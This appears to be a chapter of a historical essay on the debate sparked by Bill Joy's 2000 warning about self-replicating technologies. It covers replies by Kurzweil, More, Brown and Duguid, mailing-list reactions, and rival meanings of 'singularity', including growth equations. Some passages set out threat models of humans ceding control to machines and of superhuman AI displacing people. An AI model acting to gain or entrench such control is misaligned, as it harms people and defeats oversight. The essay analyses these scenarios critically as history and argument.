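The part of the book that troubled Joy most was a long quotation about a world in which machines do everything better than people. Its author expected machines to gain control without seizing it. People would leave one decision after another to them, because machines would decide better, until the system was too complex for people to run and turning it off "would amount to suicide". If people kept control, it would belong to a small elite that no longer needed other people's labour. The elite might kill everyone else, let them die out, or keep them as contented and unfree as domestic animals.

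The reader learns only after turning the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. He began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions when they discovered who had written the passage. He also flew to Los Angeles to consult the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

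Hillis meant his answer to reassure, but it comes close to describing what Kaczynski feared. In the quoted passage, people lose control through convenience. Most of Joy's essay concerns a different danger, that someone will release something that cannot be recalled.

### From faster chips to relinquishment

Joy started with hardware. He had helped design three microprocessor architectures, and until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to end around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as circuit elements, changed his mind, and he now expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030. That is 20 doublings in 30 years, far fewer than the 33 or so needed for Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy the power of 1,000 brains by 2029. Joy thought it was enough, though by Kurzweil's figures it would give a $1,000 computer about an eighth of the power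 of a human brain.

Joy had much less evidence about the software. He admitted that in all his years of design work he had never felt that he was building an intelligent machine. He still inferred from the hardware that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and he thought it "only a small step" from one such robot to a robot species. Lanier's complaint about software, which appeared later that year, applies to both inferences. Joy knew the problem firsthand from 20 years of trying to make computers reliable. He concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things, so a future full of robots would probably go wrong.

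Joy's main argument was that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (robots the size of molecules) could replicate themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so an individual or a small group could cause destruction that had once required a state. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing the technologies for profit and had no commercial reason to publicise the risks.

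In genetics, Joy feared a plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist driven mad by grief makes a disease that kills selectively. In nanotechnology, he feared "gray goo", artificial bacteria that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. The engineer Eric Drexler had described this possibility in *Engines of Creation*. For robots, Joy borrowed a comparison from Moravec. After a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals wiped out nearly all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years, and Moravec thought that superior robots in a free market would likewise price people out of existence.

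Joy did not trust defences against these technologies. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He also asserted that shields against dangerous robots and organisms would be as risky as the things they were meant to stop. He gave no example, and the claim is hard to believe for genetics, since vaccines and disease monitoring protect people from plagues without being comparably dangerous.

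Joy cited two estimates to show how high the stakes were. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy gave no time span for either estimate, and the numbers mean little without one. A 30 percent risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 1.2 percent a year, but over 500 years it is about 0.07 percent. Both estimates are also personal judgements. They show that two well-informed people were worried, and Kurzweil's is striking because he was the optimist in the debate.

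If the technologies were this dangerous and shields would not work, Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative. By this he meant that people should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting their "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

### Joy's precedents

Joy's hopeful example was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, which was followed by international conventions against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He reasoned that such weapons took enormous effort to create but could then be copied easily, so the United States was safer if it never created them. His cautionary example was the atomic bomb. The project began out of fear of Hitler, but the physicists continued it after Germany surrendered, and a 1946 plan for international control failed.

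Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police, because the same laboratory work has both commercial and military uses. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, an ethical code for scientists like the Hippocratic oath, and people willing to blow the whistle even if they suffered greatly for it.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of two decades, and the convention has never had its own inspection system. It also bans weapons but leaves biologists free to study the organisms, so it is a precedent only for giving up certain products, which is much less than giving up a kind of knowledge.

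Joy never listed the research he wanted to stop. When Joel Garreau of *The Washington Post* asked him how he personally would halt the process, Joy talked about Sun's efforts to innovate ethically and then gave up, saying "I'm trailing off here," according to a copy of the report sent to SL4.

### Kurzweil: give up less

Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He wrote that he had helped alert Joy to the dangers, and that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. But he disagreed with Joy about how much research to give up.

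He thought nobody could give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because it was the end result of engineers in every industry making things smaller, not a single project. He quoted Kaczynski again, this time for the claim that people cannot keep the good parts of modern technology and discard the bad. Medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, computing and much else. A broad ban, he argued, would deny treatments to millions of people with cancer and other diseases, and would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

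Going underground would slow the work, since a secret group would lack open journals, ordinary investors and most potential recruits. But Kurzweil's argument is strong where Joy's premise is true, because if knowledge alone is enough to build a catastrophic weapon, inspectors have almost nothing to look for. If the work needs large laboratories, inspectors can find it, but then the lone fanatic is less of a threat. Joy's best answer would be that a field may need large laboratories to make its first discoveries but very little once they are published. A ban would then have to come early, before anyone could be sure it was necessary.

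Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment and gave two examples. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed that nanotechnologists should never build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnologist, had designed a "broadcast architecture" in which a replicator must fetch its instructions from a secure central server, which can withhold them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technological "immune" responses and computer-assisted police surveillance, which would reduce privacy. The design rules would prevent many accidents but would not stop someone who ignored them in order to cause harm.

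He relied on defence for that case, and he offered computer viruses as a test. When these first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. He estimated that by 2000 the damage they did was worth much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and argued that this strengthened his argument, because people release such viruses casually when they are not deadly, and the world would respond far more intensely to something that was.

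That may be so, but defenders of computers usually work after the fact. A virus infects a computer, a company studies it and sends out a fix, and the victims restore their files. A fix that came after a plague had started would not help the people it had already killed. Average losses are also a poor measure of the danger Joy had in mind, which was a single event so bad that there would be no second chance to mount a defence.

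### More: the cost of stopping

Max More replied to Joy for the Extropy Institute in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), five months before Kurzweil did. He criticized Joy at length for not having read the relevant work, but his own account of the conversation that prompted the debate mistakenly had Kurzweil talking to Moravec.

More called relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it. He argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so they had little chance of stopping every company and hidden group from working on something smaller. If the responsible countries alone gave up the research, they would disarm themselves. He concluded that open societies should speed up their research to have the best defences when somebody else attacked. He also mentioned a third objection,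 that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but left it for another essay.

More is probably right that a complete, worldwide ban was out of reach, but that doesn't make acceleration safe. If every government reasons as he does, the result is the arms race that Joy considered perhaps the greatest risk. An incomplete ban might still be worth having if it slowed the most dangerous work while defences caught up, although that depends on how far ahead of the others the countries observing it are.

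More objected on ethical grounds that relinquishment would abandon the sick. Implants were already restoring hearing, and he expected genetics and nanotechnology to deal with cancer, heart disease and eventually ageing itself. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. More thought Joy had likewise made his choice look easy by leaving out most of what would be lost. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people tolerate only because it happens to one person at a time.

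Giving up research would mean losing some medical benefits. Joy acknowledged the promised cures but never said how many he would forgo. The harm would depend on which research was given up. Halting all genetic engineering would lead to a great many deaths, but a ban on building deadlier pathogens would lead to few. The comparison with ageing also leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. More's disagreement with Joy was partly about values, which no forecast could settle. He wrote that even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for someone who valued knowledge and progress above safety.

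### Brown and Duguid: the missing brakes

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had left out society. They replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) and extended the argument in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). The longer version opens with R. M. Langer, a physicist who in 1940 promised household atomic power and cars with a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter. Technical obstacles, protest, regulation and the interests of coal and gas producers got in the way. Brown and Duguid argued that Langer had missed these because he had "tunnel vision" and looked at the technology alone, extending its path in a straight line.

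They thought Joy was making the same mistake, only more pessimistically. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but their makers soon faced consumer boycotts, protests in India and regulatory obstacles in Europe, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. The criticism also applies to Kurzweil's curves, though his name appears in neither version.

Brown and Duguid also disputed that replication is automatic. Any replicator depends on its surroundings, and an artificial one would at first be feeble and survive only in carefully controlled conditions, which people could change. Malthus had made a similar error about human beings. His figures implied that by 2000 the population would grow 256-fold and food production only nine-fold. The population actually grew about six-fold, and food production kept up. His alarm had meanwhile helped to justify harsh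 poor laws, and Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerating the new threats could do similar damage to civil liberties.

Of the replies, this is the best on how societies normally handle technology and the weakest on Joy's worst case. Boycotts work on companies that need customers, but they wouldn't stop a person who wants to release a plague. Later progress has also undercut their confidence about robots. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old, and they cited a poll at a robotics conference in 2000 where experts rated the chance of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. Today's language models are much better than a five-year-old at most uses of language.

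Brown and Duguid were closer to Joy than their titles suggest. They called for radically new institutions, like those that followed industrialisation and the atomic bomb, and hoped his warning would help prevent what he predicted. A treaty against certain kinds of research would be one such institution. They mainly objected that Joy relied too much on individual scientists refusing to work.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that any institution could choose well which research to give up. In excerpts that the Foresight Institute posted, he pointed out that people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies in advance.

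### The argument on the lists

On 13 March 2000, M. E. Smith, who read the Extropians' archive without subscribing, was surprised to find nothing there about Joy's essay and wrote in to recommend it. In *The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Smith called the essay thoughtful and "quite anti-extropian", and predicted that a "powerful majority" of people would come to share Joy's wish to prevent the end of humanity.

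Someone replied the same day that this phrase could mean two things. Extropians, the writer said, would not support a world of mindless grey goo or one in which a biotechnological mistake killed everyone. But they accepted that people might change until they were no longer biological, and some, like Moravec, would not mind if machines replaced people entirely, as children replace their parents. The archived copy is missing the writer's name, but it was probably Hal Finney. A similar post from that October is also missing its writer's name, and Samantha Atkins's reply quotes that post with Finney's address.

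Finney made the argument about children under his own name in January 2001. He asked why people who can accept that they will die and their children will live on should be horrified that their machines will live on. One answer is that children do not usually kill their parents, whereas Moravec's robots would price living people out of food and energy. Finney's distinction still matters for relinquishment, because people who want to prevent grey goo would ban different things from people who want to keep humanity biological.

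Finney also made a more practical criticism in June 2000, complaining that Joy had lumped together three technologies with different risks. Finney mainly feared misuse of nanotechnology and accidents with biotechnology, though he thought biological weapons were probably an even greater danger. He saw a subtler problem with AI, which was that people would have to live in a world where they might no longer be the most intelligent beings. By contrast, More had dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with the other two.

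Others on the list were angrier, or gloomier. One member called the essay ["pretty standard Luddite stuff"](More's reply to him).

Jim Fehlinger (2000), in *Bill Joy*, was irritated that Joy had compared his warning to Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Pruitt (2000), in *The future doesn't need us*, feared that the essay would become a sales brochure for "the statist crowd". Ken Clements was more cheerful and expected a "watershed event", because a leading engineer had told the public that "This Stuff is Real". But he thought that humanity was past the point of no return and would have to modify itself to survive.

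A member forwarded the *Washington Post* report to SL4 on 12 March. Three weeks later Greg A, the head of a company called Fact Technologies, said he had the answer Joy lacked. He proposed that people extend their control through automation of the kind his company was developing, while restraining its growth enough to preserve "our essential humanity". He did not explain who would restrain it, a question Joy had been unable to answer.

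*Wired* printed a selection of readers' letters in July under the heading *Rants & Raves* (2000) and described the response as overwhelming. The response in Silicon Valley was cooler. Merkle told Wired (2000) that the existing market had worked well so far and that it seemed premature to walk away from it. Joy doubted that attitudes would change much, because people are "not very good about reacting to something that hasn't happened yet".

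By February 2001 Yudkowsky was telling the Extropians that the threats Joy described were all "more or less real" and that only Joy's remedies were unworkable. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI. Their proposal depends on monitoring large collections of advanced chips, so it assumes that superhuman AI requires scarce, traceable materials. Joy thought the new technologies would not need such materials.

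## What "singularity" meant on KurzweilAI.net, Extropians and SL4

The third dispute was over the meaning of "singularity." When Kurzweil's book came out, the word was used mainly by Vinge and his readers, who meant the arrival of minds better than ours. In 2001 Kurzweil took it up, gave it a different meaning and brought it to a much larger audience.

### KurzweilAI.net and the précis

Kurzweil launched the website KurzweilAI.net on 22 February 2001 at the TED11 conference in Monterey, California. The press release, *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001), presented it as a place where the educated public could explore the ideas of "leading visionaries". Ramona, the site's animated hostess, answered typed questions aloud and could explain hundreds of topics. Kurzweil also performed as Ramona at the conference, using a system that turned him into a virtual singer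 in real time. He continued his argument with Joy over relinquishment on the site, and visitors could argue with each other in a forum called MindX.

Finney told the Extropians about the site within two days, mentioning Ramona's "flirtatious wink". Michael Butler (2001), replying in *Stand-Ins, was Re*, found her too fidgety and thought other characters made with the same software looked creepy when they stopped smiling. Finney was more interested in an essay on the site that summarized Kurzweil's next book, *The Singularity Is Near*, which was not published until 2005. Kurzweil began the essay by promising $40 trillion to anyone who read and understood it. Finney joked that he had no extra $40 trillion in his pockets, but he thought the essay was pretty good. J. R. Molloy copied the text to the list in case it disappeared from the web.

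In the précis, which is nearly the same text as *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil claimed that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. Because he expected the doubling itself to speed up, he predicted that the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A steady doubling every ten years would give about 14,800. He defined the singularity as technological change so fast and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In his account, the rupture is only apparent, since growth rates stay finite and the break exists for people who cannot keep up. He expected most people to keep up by merging with their machines.

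Kurzweil and Vinge both expected superhuman machines, but they meant different things by "singularity." Vinge meant the arrival of a superhuman mind. Kurzweil saw such a mind as one of several technologies that would mature together, and he used the word for the nearly vertical part of their combined growth. His singularity is hard to date because an exponential curve has no special point at which it turns steep. What he called the "knee of the curve" moves when someone redraws the chart to a different scale.

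Yudkowsky had objected to definitions of this kind before Kurzweil adopted one. When the Extropians discussed the word in July 2001, he reposted a letter he had published in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000. In it, he wrote that Vinge first used the term for the difficulty of predicting a future containing beings smarter than the author. Other people then tried to calculate a date by comparing Moore's law with the processing power of the brain. Others, including Yudkowsky, speculated half-seriously about infinite growth. If computing speed doubles every two years with people doing the research, then AIs running on those computers might need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Those intervals never add up to more than four years.

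He thought people had mixed all this together until any graph that shot up to infinity counted as a singularity. He noted that world population fitted a curve that became infinite in 2029, which had nothing to do with intelligence. He wanted to keep the word for the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of prediction.

### Max More's three senses

A year after the launch, Kurzweil's site published a dialogue in which he and Max More tried to sort out the meanings. More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, began with three definitions from More:

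- **Prediction horizon:** a time beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. It may be a fixed date, or it may recede as people advance.
- **Runaway AI:** human-level AI leads immediately to superintelligent AI, which leaves people behind unless it chooses to raise them to its level by uploading. More associated this with Moravec.
- **Surge:** a fast but continuous passage from the human condition to a "posthuman" one without ageing and with far greater intelligence. Different people could be at different stages of it at the same time.

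Max More expected the surge between 2020 and 2100, most likely around mid-century, but said it was not inevitable. He also worried about the idea's effect on people. He thought a sudden transformation on a known date, brought about by other people's work, sounded too much like the Christian rapture, in which God takes believers up to heaven. He called people who simply waited for the transformation "Passive Singularitarians", and complained that some advocates of very long lives neither exercised nor ate well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time.

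Kurzweil shared Max More's dislike of passivity but suggested that the longing for salvation might exist "precisely to anticipate the Singularity". More asked who could have given people such an inclination. Kurzweil then called it a useful survival tool for a species able to extend its own abilities. This is a much weaker claim, since a trait can be useful without anticipating anything.

More also expected the slower parts of technology and society to hold back the faster ones. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose in the mid-1990s, because companies first had to reorganise their work, and that programming tools were improving slowly. Kurzweil answered that some people still plough with oxen without slowing Intel down. Intel does not need those people, but it does need programmers, so his reply does not answer More's point about programming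 tools.

### The equations: a surge or a wall

Kurzweil agreed with More that the singularity would be a surge, and he supported this with a mathematical model from the précis. In the model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Without the constants:

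V = W and dW/dt = V, so dW/dt = W

The solution is W = e^t, an ordinary exponential, which becomes very large but is finite at every date.

Moravec had told Kurzweil in an email of 15 February 1999, six weeks after the book came out, that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. Suppose a better algorithm halves the work, a better chip design gets twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a better circuit fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together they give an eightfold gain. On this view computing power grows exponentially with knowledge, so V = exp(W). The equation is now dW/dt = exp(W), and its solution is:

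W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t

Here time runs from negative values up to zero. V is 1 at one unit of time before zero, 1,000 at a thousandth of a unit before zero, and infinite at zero. Zero is the "wall", a date beyond which the equations give no answer.

Moravec then weakened his assumption, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching more knowledge takes more computing. The infinity remained even when V was only W^2. He concluded that it must first appear somewhere between V = W and V = W^2, a region he found "analytically hard to deal with".

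The region is easier than he thought. If V = W^p, then dW/dt = W^p. Starting from W = 1, the solution for any p above 1 is:

W = (1 − (p − 1)t)^(−1/(p − 1))

The outer bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(p − 1), which makes W infinite. This happens at a finite time for any power p above 1.

| Assumption | Time until W is infinite, starting from W = 1 |
|---|---|
| V = W | never |
| V = W^1.1 | 10 |
| V = W^2 | 1 |
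| V = exp(W) | 0.37 |

Early data would hardly distinguish the top two rows. After one unit of time, W is 2.72 if V = W and 2.87 if V = W^1.1. After nine units, the values are about 8,100 and 10 billion. Nobody in 2002 could measure "world knowledge" well enough to tell which assumption was right, or even say what its units were.

Kurzweil also derived infinite computing power at a finite time. If spending on computers grows in proportion to knowledge (W) too, total computing power is W^2, and in his version W = tan(t), which is infinite at t = π/2. He conceded that only "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions" separates this result from rapid growth that stays finite. He found the infinite result hard to imagine, so he assumed that the formulas stop just short of infinity. That is more a preference than an argument. A better reason is that computers need matter and energy, so computing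 power can't become infinite, and something missing from the equations must limit growth first. The infinite result shows where the model fails, but little about what happens there.

His claim in the précis that growth stays finite therefore depended on V = W, which he called a conservative assumption in the same text.

In the version he preferred, spending, N, grows exponentially at its own rate, so dW/dt = N × V. He printed a solution of the form (b^(ct))^(dt) and called it a double exponential, but it simplifies to b^(cdt^2), an exponential of t squared, in which the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. With N = e^(nt) and W = 1 at the start, the correct solution to his equations is W = exp((e^(nt) − 1)/n). This is a true double exponential, in which the growth rate rises by the same percentage every year.

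The slip doesn't undermine his conclusion, but the corrected model is hard to reconcile with his own data. In the corrected model, the growth rate of computing power rises in proportion to spending. On the curve Kurzweil fitted to 49 machines, that rate rises 3.4-fold in a century. He put spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year, so the model implies spending of nearly $300 billion a year in 1900, when computing was done with punched-card tabulators. The model produces a curve of the right general shape but doesn't explain why the measured curve has the shape it does.

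### The chat with Vinge

Kurzweil told More that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but that the singularity would come around 2045, when nanotechnology, biotechnology and other technologies had also matured. He repeated this on 11 June 2002 in an online chat on SCIFI.COM, hosted by the science-fiction editor Gardner Dozois. The transcript, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), shows that the two agreed on a good deal. Vinge recalled Moravec's remark that people whose own intellects keep improving would see no singularity, and said that for people with only human intellects the change could be "pretty unknowable". Kurzweil said that they were thinking alike.

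Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked how Kurzweil could expect superintelligent AI in 2029 but no tear in "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. Kurzweil answered that one machine passing the Turing test would not change history at once. People would have to build many more, the machines would have to evolve into true superintelligences, and all this would have to combine with nanotechnology, which "will take a bit longer".

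Vinge thought it might not. Later in the chat he said that second- and third-generation superhuman minds might follow within weeks. Whether weeks or Kurzweil's sixteen years is more plausible depends on who does the research after 2029. Sixteen years is not a long time for several technologies to mature if people still do most of the work, but it is very long if the researchers are machines that think much faster than people, unless experiments and factories slow them down. Kurzweil didn't say whether he had people or machines in mind.

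Yudkowsky also asked Kurzweil and Vinge what they would say to the first team about to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil replied that the threshold was not so clear-cut, since programs could already improve themselves within narrow limits. His advice was "Respect your elders". Vinge had no surefire advice, but he thought arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in "hellish disasters".

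### Yudkowsky's charge on SL4

Four days later, Yudkowsky wrote to SL4 in exasperation, answering Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list who had defended Kurzweil. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2002) quotes Goertzel as saying that Kurzweil was working to help people understand the singularity. Goertzel was sure that Kurzweil did so partly to nudge it in a better direction, one less polluted by fear and incomprehension.

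Yudkowsky argued that Kurzweil wanted to convince audiences that the singularity would happen, not to steer it. Saying that a person's actions could improve the outcome implies that without them the singularity might go wrong or not happen, so Kurzweil, in Yudkowsky's view, treated such claims as weaknesses in his case. Yudkowsky said that for the same reason Kurzweil would never admit that a general understanding of intelligence might produce AI sooner than reverse engineering the brain.

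The last accusation is false. Kurzweil had told More in February that brain reverse engineering was not the only way to human-level AI, only an "existence proof of a viable path". Goertzel also had a point about safety, because Kurzweil had publicly supported regulation and design rules for nanotechnology in his reply to Joy. On timing, Yudkowsky was closer to the truth. Kurzweil compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones that a river flows around. When a programmer in the June chat asked how to help with research leading to the singularity, Kurzweil answered that it would emerge from thousands of smaller advances and named no project to join.

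The programme of a Foresight Institute meeting that April already showed the difference. In *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs*, Amara Angelica (2002) listed Kurzweil's session as "Brainstorms in Accelerating Change" and Yudkowsky's as "Reaching for a Swifter and Safer Singularity". Yudkowsky, who later called for a halt to superhuman AI, complained in 2002 that Kurzweil did nothing to speed it up.

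Yudkowsky also charged that Kurzweil's singularity was just "the ordinary progress of technology", in which industry would produce superhuman minds as it had produced earlier products, and then continue at the same pace. He recalled asking Kurzweil at the April meeting why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil replied that such AIs were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course.

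The précis seems at first to contradict this. In it, Kurzweil asked what a thousand scientists could do if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's scientists and worked a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use it to make themselves even more intelligent. Once they were a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. This is very close to what Yudkowsky and Vinge meant by the singularity, so Yudkowsky was wrong to imply that Kurzweil had never thought of it.

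But Kurzweil's forecast includes no speedup from machines taking over research. On his fitted curve, the doubling time of computing power is about ten months in 2029 and still about eight months in 2045. If scientists a thousand times faster took over the work and nothing else held them up, ten months would shrink to about seven hours. The curve has no bend in 2029 because Kurzweil fitted it to machines that humans designed. His equations also have no term for human researchers, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power in both 1900 and 2050, so the date when machines begin to do the thinking doesn't affect the results.

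The smooth curve could hold if each doubling were harder than the last, so that the industry needed superhuman researchers just to keep its usual pace. The extra intelligence would have to offset the extra difficulty almost exactly for decades, and Kurzweil gave no reason to think it would. Still, this defense would explain the remark about Moore's law, and it fits Hanson's observation that a century of faster computers had not much increased the rate of economic progress.

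Yudkowsky still thought Kurzweil probably did more good than harm, since people who searched the web for Kurzweil's "pseudo-Singularity" might find the real one. He called Kurzweil "a man with an idea" and wished he knew how to turn such people into people with a cause.

### The two meanings after 2002

Both sides kept using the word. When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised Kurzweil's book in 2006, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the metaphor referred to the event horizon around a black hole, where density is not infinite but an outsider has difficulty seeing further in. This brought him closer to More's prediction horizon. The following year, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky divided singularity thinking into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence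 Explosion. He now treated Kurzweil's view as a separate school rather than a misunderstanding of Vinge's. The mildest versions of all three are compatible, but the strong versions conflict because nobody can extend a smooth curve past the arrival of superhuman minds and also hold that such minds make the future unpredictable.

Kurzweil still gives the dates 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction for 2045, a billionfold increase in intelligence through merging with machines.

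Kurzweil also has a bet on 2029 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who predicted in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) that no computer would have passed the Turing test by then. The bet is still open, and the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Forecasters on the site Metaculus give Kurzweil's side an 85% chance, in response to Matthew Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

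A win for Kurzweil would not settle his argument with Yudkowsky, which concerns what happens once machines do the research.
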